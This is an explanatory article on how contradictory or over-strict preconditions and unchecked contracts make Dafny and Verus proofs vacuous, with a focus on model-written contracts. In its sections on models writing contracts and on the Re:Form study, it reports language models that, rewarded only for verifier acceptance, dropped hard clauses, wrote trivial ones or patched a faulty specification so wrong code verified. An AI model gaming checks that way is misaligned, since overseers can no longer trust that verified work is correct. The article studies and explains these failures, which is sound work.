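# Contradictory preconditions, missing frame conditions and unproved termination in model-written Dafny and Verus contracts

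## How a verifier uses a contract

Program verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program does what its authors intend. A program verifier automates much of this work. It takes source code and a contract, a set of clauses attached to a routine that state what the routine may assume, what it must deliver and what it may change. The verifier tries to prove that the code meets the contract on every possible input, so a defective contract can let wrong code pass. Three such defects are preconditions that no input satisfies, contracts that don't specify what must stay unchanged, and proofs that hold only if the program returns. These defects matter more now that language models write contracts as well as code.

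Dafny is a programming language with a verifier built into its compiler. It began at Microsoft Research, and Amazon now supports its development. According to *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (2024), Amazon wrote authorization and encryption logic for its cloud platform in Dafny and put the generated Java code into production. Verus is a verifier for Rust, a language used for low-level systems software, and its users add contracts to ordinary Rust functions. Both tools use an SMT solver, usually Z3, for their proofs. An SMT solver is an automatic prover for logical formulas involving things like arithmetic and arrays.

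A test runs the program on one input and compares the output with an expected answer. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), C. A. R. Hoare wrote that programmers usually try particular cases, fix what goes wrong, and after a reasonable variety of successes believe that the program will always work. A verifier instead treats the inputs as unknowns and reasons about all of them together without running the program, so one proof can cover arrays of every length. The contracts don't slow the finished program down, because the Dafny compiler omits them from the executable and Verus erases them before compilation.

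In exchange, somebody has to write down precisely what the program should do. According to the official Dafny tutorial, this replaces the burden of writing bug-free code with that of writing bug-free annotations, which is easier because annotations are shorter.

### The Search routine

The example below, Search, adapts the binary search in the Dafny tutorial. It takes an array of integers in strictly ascending order and a key, and returns the key's index, or a negative number if the key is absent.

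```dafny
predicate StrictlySorted(a: array<int>)
  reads a
{
  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] < a[j]
}

method Search(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (pos: int)
  requires StrictlySorted(a)
  ensures pos >= 0 ==> pos < a.Length && a[pos] == key
  ensures pos < 0 ==> forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] != key
{
  var lo := 0;
  var hi := a.Length;
  while lo < hi
    invariant 0 <= lo <= hi <= a.Length
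    invariant forall i ::
      0 <= i < lo || hi <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] != key
  {
    var mid := (lo + hi) / 2;
    if a[mid] < key {
      lo := mid + 1;
    } else if key < a[mid] {
      hi := mid;
    } else {
      return mid;
    }
  }
  return -1;
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which must hold whenever a program calls Search. The two `ensures` lines are the postcondition, which must hold whenever Search returns. The arrow `==>` means "implies", and `forall` ranges over all integers. A predicate is a named true-or-false property, and its `reads` clause lists the memory its value may depend on.

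Both `ensures` lines are necessary. Without the line about negative results, the body `return -1` would meet the contract on every input. Without the line about non-negative results, `return 0` would also meet it on every input. With both lines in place, exactly one answer is correct when the key is present, because strict order rules out duplicates. When the key is absent, any negative number is correct.

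The `invariant` lines are not part of the contract. They are hints for the proof, and callers never see them.

### Checking the body

When Dafny checks the body of Search, it assumes the precondition, works through the statements and tries to prove the postcondition. The standard notation for this kind of claim is the Hoare triple, which goes back to Hoare's paper and is now usually written {P} C {Q}, where P is the precondition, C is the code and Q is the postcondition. In lecture slides on verifier construction, Dafny's designer K. Rustan M. Leino (2008) reads the triple as saying that every terminating execution of C that starts in a state satisfying P ends in a state satisfying Q and does not go wrong, for example by reading past the end of an array. Because the triple covers only terminating executions, Dafny checks termination separately.

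To turn a triple into a formula that a solver can handle, verifiers calculate backwards. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, introduced the weakest precondition, wp(C, Q): the least demanding condition on the starting state from which C is certain to end in a state satisfying Q. Dijkstra's definition also guarantees that C terminates, whereas the version in Leino's slides leaves termination out. If P is at least as strong as this least demanding condition, the triple holds. So the formula to prove is

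**P ⇒ wp(C, Q)**

and this is the verification condition. Barnett and Leino, in *Weakest-Precondition of Unstructured Programs*, define a verification condition as a logical formula whose validity implies that the program meets its specification. "Valid" means true for all values of the variables.

A handful of rules is enough to calculate wp for simple code:

```text
wp(x := E, Q)     =  Q with E substituted for x
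wp(S; T, Q)       =  wp(S, wp(T, Q))
wp(assert A, Q)   =  A ∧ Q
wp(assume A, Q)   =  A ⇒ Q
```

`assert A` requires the verifier to prove A at that point, while `assume A` lets it treat A as true. In Leino's slides, checking a routine means checking the sequence "assume P; C; assert Q". The rules above turn that sequence into P ⇒ wp(C, Q). The precondition is on the left of the implication, so it can only help the proof.

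Loops need more, because the verifier cannot know how many times a loop will run. The programmer therefore supplies a loop invariant J, a condition that holds on entry and after every iteration. For a loop with guard E and body S, the verifier then has three things to prove:

- J holds when execution reaches the loop.
- From any state where J and E hold, one run of S restores J. As a formula, J ∧ E ⇒ wp(S, J).
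- From any state where J holds and E is false, whatever follows the loop leads to the postcondition.

The verifier checks one arbitrary iteration and discards all facts about the variables that the loop changes, except those stated in the invariant. A correct loop can therefore fail verification when its invariant is too weak.

In Search, the entry condition is easy to prove because `lo` starts at 0 and `hi` at the length of the array. No index lies outside the range still to be searched, so the claim that the key is absent outside it holds trivially.

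The verifier next checks that one iteration preserves the invariant. If the middle element is smaller than the key, the code executes `lo := mid + 1`. By the assignment rule, the verifier must prove the invariant with `mid + 1` in place of `lo`. The bounds part becomes `0 <= mid + 1 <= hi <= a.Length`, which follows because the midpoint of a non-empty range is always below `hi`. The other part becomes the condition that the key is absent from every position up to and including `mid`. The code has compared the key only with `a[mid]`, but the precondition requires the array to be ascending, so no earlier element exceeds `a[mid]`, which is smaller than the key. Without the `requires` clause, this step fails. The proof for the branch that lowers `hi` is symmetric.

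The verifier still has to check the two exits. At `return mid` the middle element is neither smaller nor larger than the key, so it equals the key, and the bounds show that `mid` is a legal index. At `return -1` the loop guard is false, so the invariant implies `lo == hi`. No elements are left to search, so the key is absent from the whole array and the postcondition about negative results holds.

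Dafny translates the program into a simpler intermediate language called Boogie, generates verification conditions from that, and sends them to the solver (Leino, 2016, *Specification and Verification of Object-Oriented Software*). If the solver proves them, Dafny reports success. If it does not, the code may not match the contract, or the solver may need help to prove something that is true. According to the tutorial, these two cases can be difficult to tell apart.

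Verus follows the same scheme, with some differences that come from Rust. Dafny's `int` is a mathematical integer of unlimited size, but executable Rust integers have a fixed width, and Verus requires a proof that arithmetic on them does not overflow. The Verus guide illustrates this with a function `octuple`, which multiplies an 8-bit integer by eight through repeated doubling. Verus rejects the function unless a precondition keeps the argument between −16 and 15. Verus would also report a possible overflow at `lo + hi` in a direct translation of Search into Rust.

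### Checking a call

When another routine calls Search, the roles of the clauses swap over.

| Clause | When the verifier checks the body | When the verifier checks a call |
|---|---|---|
| `requires` | assumption | proof obligation |
| `ensures` | proof obligation | assumption |

In the encoding from Leino's slides, the verifier replaces the call with three steps, none of which includes the routine's body. It first proves the precondition, with the actual arguments in place of the parameters. It then gives arbitrary values to the result and to any memory that the contract allows the routine to change. Finally, it assumes the postcondition.

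Suppose a caller has the array [2, 5, 9] and searches for 5. Dafny must first prove that the array is strictly ascending; with [9, 2, 5] it would report an error at the call. After the call, Dafny's only facts about the result `r` are the two `ensures` clauses. A negative `r` would mean that no element equals 5, which is false, so `r` must be a legal index that holds 5. The only such index is 1, provided that the call has not changed the array. The contract's write permissions determine whether it may. If the caller instead searches for 4 and then asserts `r == -1`, Dafny rejects the assertion because the contract guarantees only a negative number, even though the body does return −1 in this case.

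The official guides use the same effect to teach beginners. In the Dafny tutorial, a method `Abs` computes the absolute value correctly, but its postcondition guarantees only a non-negative result. Dafny cannot prove that a call to `Abs(3)` returns 3, because a method that always returns 0 would satisfy the same contract. In the Verus guide, Verus cannot prove that a call to `octuple(10)` returns 80 until `octuple` has a postcondition relating its result to its argument.

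A verifier deliberately ignores a routine's body when checking its callers. This lets the tool check each routine separately, which keeps the formulas small, and lets a programmer replace one implementation with another without re-proving the callers. Hoare anticipated both uses, treating the proof of a subroutine as a lemma in the proof of any program that calls it.

But it also means that a defect in a contract spreads to callers, which rely on the postcondition. Checking a call would not reveal that the postcondition guarantees nothing or that its proof rests on a bad assumption. Some routines have no proof at all. Verus users can mark a function as `external_body`, and Verus then accepts its contract and ignores its code. This is common for input and output, where verified code meets unverified code. Such a routine is a trusted declaration, which means that its entire contract is assumed.

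### When a language model writes the contract

Traditionally, a person writes the contract and the verifier checks the code against it. The code may come from anywhere, including a language model, because a proof is equally valid whoever wrote the program. *AxDafny* (2026), a paper on generating verified Dafny code, distinguishes program synthesis, which produces the executable code, from proof synthesis, which produces the invariants and assertions that verification needs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that a model working in Dafny often needs only compact annotations that give the solver the right intermediate facts, rather than a long proof script.

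A verifier will normally reject a model's work if the code or proof contains a mistake. It may not catch a mistake in the contract, because it checks the code and proof against that contract. When one model writes the contract, code and proof together, it can resolve a verification error by changing any of the three.

Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula (2025) report a small instance of this in *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation*. In their prototype chatbot, the model turns a user's request into a Dafny specification, describes it in plain language for the user to approve, and then writes code and proof hints until Dafny accepts them. As a demonstration, they asked for a number sequence in which each term is the sum of the previous three, but deliberately mistyped the last term of the rule as n−4 instead of n−3. The mistyped definition makes no sense at n = 3,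 because it refers to a term at position −1. The model added a starting value for position 3, which made the definition consistent, and the program verified even though it defined the wrong sequence. The plain-language summary mentioned the extra value, so the user could correct the typo. An automated pipeline without that conversation would have produced a verified program with no sign of the error.

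Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced this pipeline in *Verified but Vacuous* using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7. They ran it ten times on each of the 164 short Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 samples (99.1%), but only 5.3% of the accepted samples contained any `ensures` clause. The other 94.7% had no functional postcondition to prove, so acceptance established little more than that the code terminates without run-time errors.

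The pattern held on two other sets of programming problems:

| Benchmark | Samples accepted by Dafny | Accepted samples with any postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | about 10.6% |

The most likely explanation for the missing postconditions is the prompt's format. The worked example that Li and colleagues gave their model shows a method with no postcondition, followed by the user's test cases as `expect` statements, which Dafny checks when the program runs but assumes during verification. Claude Opus 4.7 copied that format. Vempaty and colleagues call this explanation plausible but did not try other prompts or other models, so the figures are poor evidence of how often models omit postconditions in general. They are better evidence of how good a measure the acceptance rate is. Most of the code was fine, with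 92.6% of the HumanEval samples passing the benchmark's basic tests, but the proofs established almost nothing about whether it was correct.

One remedy is to require a postcondition, but the postcondition can still be too weak. A pipeline by Vempaty and colleagues rejects any routine unless its postcondition refers to a predicate or function from a separate specification. Among 1,080 Rust programs in which every component had passed both this check and Dafny, 124 (11.5%) still failed hidden tests. On a second benchmark, 14.8% failed. Some of these failures could be due to faults in the translation to Rust or in the test set-up, and others to weak postconditions. The study gives the example of a routine that should return the largest number in a list. Its postcondition requires only that the result be non-negative, so a body that returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] passes.

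A stronger postcondition would fix that example, but it would not prevent the three defects studied here. A model can introduce each of them without changing either `ensures` clause of Search. It can add a precondition that contradicts the sorting requirement, so that no caller can legitimately use Search. It can let Search modify the array, which allows the body to write the key into the array instead of finding it. Or it can turn off the termination check, and Dafny will then accept a search that never returns.

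## Why a contradictory precondition makes every postcondition provable

To accept a routine with precondition P, body C and postcondition Q, a verifier has to prove P ⇒ wp(C, Q). This implication fails only in a state where P is true and wp(C, Q) is false. If no state satisfies P, the implication holds in every state, whatever C and Q are. The formula is therefore valid even if the body is wrong or has nothing to do with the contract.

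According to a 2023 blog post by the Dafny team, Dafny negates each goal and has the solver search for values that satisfy the negation. In effect, the solver looks for a counterexample: a starting state that satisfies the precondition P and from which the code C violates the postcondition Q. The proof succeeds if no counterexample exists. Usually none exists because C is correct, but if P is contradictory, none exists because no starting state satisfies P. The solver returns "unsatisfiable" in both cases, and by default Dafny reports success.

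A proof that succeeds because its assumptions contradict each other is a vacuous proof. The blog post's practical test for one is whether somebody could complete the proof without considering the goal. Vempaty and colleagues found a different problem, missing postconditions, which left the verifier with almost nothing to prove in their samples. A contradictory precondition can make a proof worthless even when the postcondition is complete and correct.

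A contradictory precondition P makes the postcondition provable even when the code contains loops, because `false` is then an adequate loop invariant. P implies it on entry, every iteration preserves it because no iteration starts in a state where it holds, and the postcondition follows from it afterwards. Nobody has to write that invariant, because the verifier discards only facts about variables that the loop changes and keeps what the precondition established about the inputs on entry. Dafny also automatically asserts that every array index is in range, every divisor is nonzero, and every termination measure decreases, and the contradiction makes these assertions provable too.

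### A version of Search that returns 7

One extra line in the contract of Search is enough to produce a vacuous proof:

```dafny
method Search(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (pos: int)
  requires StrictlySorted(a)
  requires exists i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length && a[i] == a[j]
  ensures pos >= 0 ==> pos < a.Length && a[pos] == key
  ensures pos < 0 ==> forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] != key
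{
  return 7;
}
```

The new clause requires some value to occur at two different positions. Each `requires` clause can be satisfied alone, since [2, 5, 9] meets the sorting clause and [2, 2, 9] meets the duplicate clause. But Dafny joins all the `requires` clauses of a routine with "and", and no array meets both. If the values at positions i < j are equal, they violate the sorting clause, which requires `a[i]` to be smaller than `a[j]`.

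The verification condition shows what this does to the proof. Substituting 7 for `pos` makes the `ensures` clause about negative results trivially true, because 7 is not negative. The other one becomes the claim that 7 is a legal index and that the key is there. Writing HasDuplicate(a) for the new clause, Dafny has to prove

**StrictlySorted(a) ∧ HasDuplicate(a) ⇒ 7 < a.Length ∧ a[7] = key**

The right side is false for [2, 5, 9] and for nearly every other combination of array and key. Dafny would reject the body without the duplicate clause, because [2, 5, 9] is a counterexample. Adding the clause leaves no counterexamples, so `return 7` verifies. `return 1000` would also verify, as would a contract whose only postcondition is `ensures false`.

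Both `ensures` clauses are exactly as they were, so a reviewer who reads only the postcondition sees a correct definition of searching.

### Contradictory and over-strict preconditions

Contradictory preconditions take several forms, some much harder to spot than others. The last row of the table shows a related defect that is easy to mistake for a contradictory precondition.

| Form | Example | Inputs that satisfy it |
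|---|---|---|
| Literal false | `requires false` | None |
| Clauses that clash with each other | Strictly ascending order and a repeated value | None |
| Clash with a type bound or class invariant | `requires i < 0` where `i` is unsigned | None |
| Contradiction hidden in a helper predicate | A mistyped `StrictlySorted`, with `requires a.Length > 0` | None |
| Over-strict precondition | The mistyped `StrictlySorted` alone | Only the empty array |

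A literal `false` is obvious in a contract. VerCors' *Refute* (2017), a test case for a verifier that handles Java and C among other languages, contains an empty Java method with the precondition `1==0`. The file gives the expected verdict as "Fail". Programmers sometimes write a literal `false` on purpose to mark code that must be unreachable, because the verifier then has to prove `false` at each call, which it can do only if execution never reaches that call.

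Contradictions between clauses are harder to notice, especially in a long contract. Certora, which makes a verifier for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), documents the problem with small examples. In its specification language, a `require` statement restricts the inputs under consideration, as a precondition does. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* includes a rule that requires x > 2 and x < 1 and therefore passes however the program behaves. Certora's *Vacuity* includes a rule that requires x > y and y > x and then asserts `false`. The tool marks that rule as verified unless the user turns on extra checks.

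A precondition can contradict a parameter's type. The condition `i < 0` is satisfiable for integers in general, but not for Rust's unsigned types or Dafny's `nat`, whose values start at zero. A precondition can also contradict a class invariant, which is a condition that every well-formed object of a class satisfies. Dafny programmers usually put the invariant in a predicate called `Valid()` and list that predicate among a method's preconditions. In the linked-list example in the Dafny reference manual, `Valid()` requires a node's list to contain at least one element. If a method required both `Valid()` and an empty list for the same node, no program could call it, but a reader would have to look up the predicate to notice the contradiction.

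Helper predicates are a good hiding place because people tend to read the name and skip the definition. Here is `StrictlySorted` with one character added:

```dafny
predicate StrictlySorted(a: array<int>)
  reads a
{
  forall i, j :: 0 <= i <= j < a.Length ==> a[i] < a[j]
}
```

The correct definition has `i < j`. With `i <= j`, the two indices can be equal, and the predicate then requires an element to be smaller than itself. No non-empty array can satisfy this, so the precondition is contradictory if the contract also has the harmless-looking `requires a.Length > 0`.

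A contradiction can also come from the routines that a specification calls. In another of Certora's examples, a rule deposits some money, transfers it, and asserts that the recipient's balance is positive. The rule passes both operations the same environment, which includes the amount of currency attached to a call. The deposit fails if that amount is zero and the transfer fails if it isn't, so no execution reaches the assertion, even though the rule's `require` statements are compatible with each other.

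Without the length clause, the mistyped `StrictlySorted` is over-strict but not contradictory, because the empty array has no positions to compare and so satisfies it. For that array, `return 7` does not meet the contract because 7 is not a legal index, but `return -1` does because the key is absent. Dafny would therefore accept a Search that never looks at the array. That proof is not vacuous, because it establishes something true about one input. Checking that some input satisfies the precondition will not reveal the problem, because the empty array does. To detect it, somebody has to try a representative input such as [2, 5, 9].

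A precondition can be too strict by degrees. If a proof succeeds with some precondition, it also succeeds with any stronger one, and `false` is the strongest. The weakest precondition is the limit beyond which the proof fails. Students on the University of Scranton's *SE 504 Spring 2026* (2026) course have to find that limit by making each `requires` clause as weak as possible while Dafny still verifies the method. By this standard, Search was slightly too strict from the beginning. Its proof uses only the fact that no earlier element exceeds a later one, so it would also work for an array with repeated values. If the contract required ordinary rather than strict sorting, [2, 2, 9] would satisfy both the sorting clause and the duplicate clause, and the contradiction would disappear.

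How strong a precondition must be also depends on the postcondition. The Dafny blog post includes a binary search that requires a sorted array but has no `ensures` clause. Dafny therefore proves only that the code does not fail, for instance by using an illegal index. The code is also safe from such failures on unsorted arrays, so the sorting clause is unnecessary, though somebody probably intended a postcondition that would have needed it.

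### Contradictions that the solver misses

A contradictory precondition makes every verification condition valid, but the solver still has to find the contradiction, and sometimes it fails. The main reason is quantifiers such as `forall i, j` in `StrictlySorted`, which stand for infinitely many individual facts. The solver cannot try them all, so it uses triggers. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) explains that a trigger is a pattern attached to a quantified formula, and that the solver considers a particular instance of the formula when an expression matching the pattern appears in the problem. *Tunable automation*, a set of slides on Verus, calls this process the primary source of both automation and incompleteness in such tools.

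In the version of Search with the duplicate clause, the solver can easily find the contradiction. The `exists` clause provides two positions and the expressions `a[i]` and `a[j]`, which match the likely trigger for the sorting clause. Instantiating the sorting clause once then implies that an element is smaller than itself.

The contradiction between the mistyped `StrictlySorted` and `requires a.Length > 0` is harder for the solver to find, because neither clause mentions a particular element. If the body is again `return 7`, the only array expression available is `a[7]`, from the postcondition. Substituting 7 for both `i` and `j`, the solver derives that 7 is not a legal index, which is consistent with an array of seven or fewer elements. To find the contradiction, it needs to try index 0, but nothing prompts it to. Dafny will then probably report that it cannot prove the postcondition,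 so the contract appears to work.

Suppose someone adds `var first := a[0];` before the return. The expression `a[0]` matches the trigger, the solver derives `a[0] < a[0]`, and the same wrong answer should verify. The precondition was already contradictory, but the solver didn't derive the contradiction until this unrelated edit. The real binary search would also expose it, because its loop reads `a[mid]` and `mid` is always a legal index. After that read, every obligation in the loop body is vacuous. Someone could change `lo := mid + 1` to `lo := mid`, which can make the loop run forever, and Dafny would report no error.

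A contradiction in the precondition does not invalidate a proof that uses only a consistent part of the assumptions, because that proof would hold without the rest. However, the Dafny manual warns that Z3 combines incomplete heuristics with some randomness, so it can miss a proof that exists, and that a small, valid change to a program can make a proof fail. Such a change can also help Z3 find a contradiction it had missed. Because Z3 can miss proofs, a failed attempt to prove `false` is weak evidence that a precondition is satisfiable.

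Tomb and Joshi found a real example when they analysed four Dafny code bases, three of them public. Dafny gives the solver background axioms, general facts about things like memory and arrays, and these contained an inconsistency about newly allocated objects. It affected proofs in only one of the four projects. The Dafny developers have since fixed the axioms.

### Who is harmed

Verifying an ordinary caller exposes the defect. If a caller passes [2, 5, 9] to the version of Search with the duplicate clause, Dafny has to prove both `requires` clauses for that array. It fails on the duplicate clause and reports an error at the call. With [2, 2, 9], it fails on the sorting clause. No argument satisfies both clauses, so Dafny reports an error at the first verified call that execution can reach.

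The quickest way to remove that error is to copy both clauses into the caller's own contract, but this makes the caller's proof vacuous too. Dafny assumes the clauses on entry to the caller, so the call verifies and the error moves up to whatever calls the caller. In a complete program, the copying can go no further than `Main`, the method where execution starts. According to the Dafny manual, `Main` may not have a `requires` clause unless the programmer marks it with the attribute `{:main}`. If all the code is verified, all the trusted declarations are accurate and `Main` has no precondition, execution never reaches a routine with a contradictory precondition.

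This protection is missing wherever there are no verified callers. An entry point with the `{:main}` attribute can have a contradictory precondition that no caller in the program has to prove. A library may be verified routine by routine without containing any call to its public functions. A standalone routine that a language model writes to answer a benchmark problem also has no verified callers.

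The most serious case is compiled code that ordinary software calls. Suppose a team verifies the defective Search, compiles it to Java, and calls it from a Java service. Java's type checker ensures that the arguments are an array and an integer, but nothing checks the `requires` clauses, because the compiled program no longer contains them. The service searches [2, 5, 9] for 5 and gets 7.

Cok and Leino point out in *Specifying the boundary between unverified and verified code* that when the caller is unverified, a routine has no guarantee that its precondition holds. With the original contract, the risk is limited to arrays that are unsorted or contain repeated values, which a careful Java programmer can avoid. But every call violates the contradictory precondition, so the proof covers none of the service's calls.

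Cok and Leino propose a different kind of precondition for this boundary, with the keyword `recommends`. Verified callers must still prove it, but the routine cannot assume it and must test the condition, stopping with an error if it is false. They decided against having the compiler generate the tests, partly because contracts often use verification-only features that cannot run. Instead, the programmer writes the tests and the verifier checks that they are adequate. A contradictory precondition would be hard to overlook under this scheme, because the routine would have to reject every input, including the first one tried.

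Cok and Leino built a prototype of the proposal for Java, but they only sketch how it could work in Dafny, using the existing `expect` statement for the run-time tests. They keep ordinary `requires` clauses for conditions too complicated to check at run time. Their array search example tests for a missing array and illegal bounds, but leaves the condition that the array is sorted as a `requires` clause. This is reasonable because testing whether an array is sorted takes longer than a binary search, but a contradiction in that clause would still go unnoticed.

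Verus has the same gap. Its *Calling verified code from unverified code* states that the tool cannot check contracts at unverified call sites and leaves that responsibility to the developer. The Verus documentation recommends putting no preconditions on functions that outside code may call, since callers are more likely to break a stronger precondition. A contradictory precondition is the extreme case because every call breaks it.

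In Rust, a contradictory precondition can lead to undefined behaviour as well as wrong answers, which means that the language no longer restricts what the program may do. Verus' *Memory safety is conditional on verification* describes a function that fetches an element of a list without Rust's usual bounds check. The precondition makes this safe by requiring a legal index, but ordinary Rust code can still cause undefined behaviour by calling the function with an index outside the list. If the precondition were contradictory, Verus would accept the unchecked access for any index, and outside callers could no longer learn from the contract which indices are safe.

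### Unsatisfiable postconditions on trusted declarations

A postcondition can also be contradictory, which undermines the proofs of callers rather than the proof of the function itself. The verifier normally catches this, because the body has to establish the postcondition and no body that returns can establish something false. It skips this check for a trusted declaration, but callers still assume the postcondition, so a false one lets them prove anything. *Your Proof Fails?* (2015) uses the term "subcontracts" for the contracts a proof relies on in this way, which are those of called functions and loops.

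The Dafny team's post demonstrates this with a method called Find, which is supposed to locate a given value in a sequence `xs`. It takes the sequence, the value and two bounds, `start` and `end`, and returns an index `i`. Its precondition requires only that both bounds be less than the length of the sequence, and its postcondition is `start < i < end`. A second method, CallFind, sets `xs` to [42, 43], calls Find with the value 43 and the bounds 0 and 1, and then asserts that `xs[i]` equals 42.

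Find has no body, as can happen in an unfinished program, so Dafny assumes its contract holds without checking it. The call in CallFind is valid because the sequence has two elements and both 0 and 1 are less than 2. Dafny then substitutes the actual arguments into the postcondition and assumes 0 < i < 1, which no integer satisfies. Because its assumptions are now contradictory, Dafny proves that `xs[i]` is 42 and that `i` is a legal index, which the expression `xs[i]` requires.

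The assertion is false for any sensible implementation. The call searches for 43, and `xs[1]` is 43, so Find should return 1. Changing the postcondition to `start <= i <= end` would leave 0 and 1 as possible results, so Dafny would reject the assertion.

Find's postcondition is contradictory only when no integer lies strictly between `start` and `end`, but the precondition allows such arguments. With a longer sequence and the arguments 0 and 2, the postcondition would require 0 < i < 2, and `i` could be 1. It would be easy to miss this flaw in a quick look at the contract or a test with a wide range. In their later paper, Tomb and Joshi use a more complete version that also requires the bounds to be non-negative and the result to point at the requested element, but it has the same flaw.

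Verifying a call exposes a contradictory precondition but not this defect. CallFind is an ordinary, reachable method with no precondition, and its call to Find satisfies everything Find requires. The error is in Find's contract, but it makes CallFind's proof worthless.

In Verus, `assume_specification` allows the same mistake as `external_body`. It attaches a contract to a function declared elsewhere, such as in a third-party library, and Verus accepts that contract without proof. Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code* warns that wrong specifications of this kind can subvert the tool's guarantees.

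Some unsatisfiable postconditions are deliberate and correct. A routine that always stops the program never returns to its caller, so `ensures false` describes it accurately. Cok and Leino use this postcondition to model a routine that always raises an error. Code after such a call is unreachable, so letting the verifier prove anything about it is harmless.

Where the routine is supposed to return, the remedy is to show that some implementation could satisfy the contract. *Modeling External State Correctly*, a page on Dafny's wiki, recommends writing a dummy implementation in Dafny for each external class. The page deals mainly with contracts that misstate which memory an external routine changes, but the method also reveals postconditions that are always false, because the dummy fails to verify. A dummy for Find would fail on the case where `start` and `end` are neighbouring values. If a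 dummy does verify, the contract is not contradictory, though the page acknowledges that it may still misdescribe the real external code.

Dafny can also test such contracts while the program runs. An option described in the Dafny manual checks the `requires` and `ensures` clauses of external routines when Dafny code calls them. If Find were external and returned 1, the program would stop, because 1 is not less than 1. The option covers calls from Dafny to external code, so it would not check the Java service's calls to the defective Search.

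Dummy implementations don't reveal the problem with Search either. They show that a postcondition is achievable assuming the precondition holds, so if the precondition is contradictory, every dummy verifies. To test a `requires` clause, somebody has to write a verified call with realistic arguments.

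## Contradictory preconditions in model-written contracts and how tools report them

Language models write many faulty preconditions, but none of the studies described here counts contradictory ones separately, so they don't show how common contradictions are. The most useful figure comes from a 2026 Verus benchmark, whose results imply that at most about 7% of the strongest tested model's preconditions were contradictory.

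A contradictory precondition admits no inputs, and an over-strict one excludes some that the routine should handle. Models also write preconditions that are too weak, which admit inputs the routine was never meant to handle. Such preconditions rarely let wrong code pass, because the verifier must prove the postcondition for more inputs, but they can make correct code impossible to verify.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates over-strict and weak preconditions with a binary search that should work on any sorted array, including one with repeated values. The table also includes the two contradictory clauses from the version of Search that returns 7.

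| Precondition | [2, 5, 9] | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | [3, 2, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: ascending, repeats allowed | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Contradictory: strictly ascending, with a repeated value | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Over-strict: strictly ascending | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Too weak: checks only the array's length | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

### Comparing a precondition with a reference

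Earlier Dafny benchmarks mainly measured how often Dafny accepts a model's output. One of them is *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods*, which tested GPT-4 and PaLM-2. A program with a contradictory precondition counts as a success on this measure.

Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, used a stricter one. They trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to add contracts and proof hints to Dafny code. Most of the training programs were translations from Python, and an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written their contracts. Models that Yan and colleagues rewarded only for Dafny's acceptance learned to leave out difficult clauses and write trivial ones. The researchers therefore added a reward for contracts at least as strong as Claude's. Writing R for the reference contract and M for the model's, Dafny has to prove two implications:

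**R_pre ⇒ M_pre**

**R_pre ⇒ (M_post ⇒ R_post)**

The first implication holds only if the model's precondition admits every input that the reference admits. An over-strict precondition therefore fails, and so does a contradictory one if at least one input satisfies the reference. A precondition weaker than the reference passes. This is reasonable because Dafny separately checks the code against the model's contract, so with a weaker precondition the proof covers more inputs.

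VERINA, a benchmark for the proof language Lean, also relies on reference contracts. According to Agarwal and colleagues, it tests separately whether a model's contract is too permissive and whether it is too strict.

The comparison is uninformative if R_pre is itself contradictory, because both implications are then true whatever the model writes. In the *Re:Form* data, a program entered the training set once Dafny accepted it, and people only spot-checked the results. A contradictory reference could have gone unnoticed, and any contract for that program would then have counted as at least as strong as the reference.

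Yan and colleagues later analysed 115 failed outputs from their 3-billion-parameter model:

| Category | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weak specification | 60 | 52.2% |
| Unverifiable specification | 51 | 44.3% |
| Trivial specification | 4 | 3.5% |

The unverifiable cases mostly had postconditions that Dafny could not prove or loop invariants that an iteration did not preserve. Three of the trivial cases had the postcondition `ensures true`, and the fourth stated that something equals itself.

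Contradictory preconditions have no category of their own, but they would probably be among the 60 weak cases. Programs in that group often verify in isolation and then fail the comparison with the reference, as a program with a contradictory precondition would. Such a program would be unlikely to appear among the unverifiable cases, because a contradiction makes proofs easier.

The "weak" group includes preconditions that are partly too strict. In one example, which uses weather data, the reference requires every field to be at least −273.15, which looks like absolute zero in Celsius applied to all the fields. The model instead required humidity and pressure to be non-negative and put no limit on the three temperatures. Its precondition is weaker than the reference for temperatures but stricter for humidity and pressure, and the stricter part makes the first implication false. The model's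 limits are arguably more sensible, since neither humidity nor pressure can be negative.

The sample is also a poor guide to how often models in general write contradictory preconditions, because Yan and colleagues had trained this model with the comparison reward, which gives no credit for a contradictory precondition when the reference is satisfiable. Training that rewarded only Dafny's acceptance would not discourage contradictions in this way.

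### An over-strict contract in full

Yan and colleagues also gave a trained model six small methods based on typical Python bugs. In one case, the model received a method that divides 100 by a given number and wrote a contract for it. With more descriptive variable names, the result is:

```dafny
method Divide100(divisor: int) returns (quotient: int)
  requires divisor != 0
  requires divisor != 0 && 100 % divisor == 0
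  ensures quotient == 100 / divisor
{
  quotient := 100 / divisor;
}
```

Dafny accepts the method, and the postcondition describes the result exactly. The only precondition the method needs is that `divisor` is not zero. The second `requires` clause repeats that condition and adds that `divisor` must divide 100 without a remainder, which nothing in the code depends on. Integer division in Dafny discards the remainder, so `100 / 3` is 33 and the method would meet its postcondition for 3 as well.

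Only 18 integers, the nine positive divisors of 100 and their negatives, satisfy the contract, so a verified caller cannot pass 3, 7 or 1,000. Yan and colleagues present the example as a success because the model made the hidden requirement of a nonzero divisor explicit. The contract does rule out zero, but it also rules out almost every valid input, and verification did not reveal this.

If the model had also added the plausible-looking clause `requires divisor > 100`, the precondition would be contradictory, because no integer above 100 divides 100. No input would satisfy it, so the body could return any number and still satisfy the contract.

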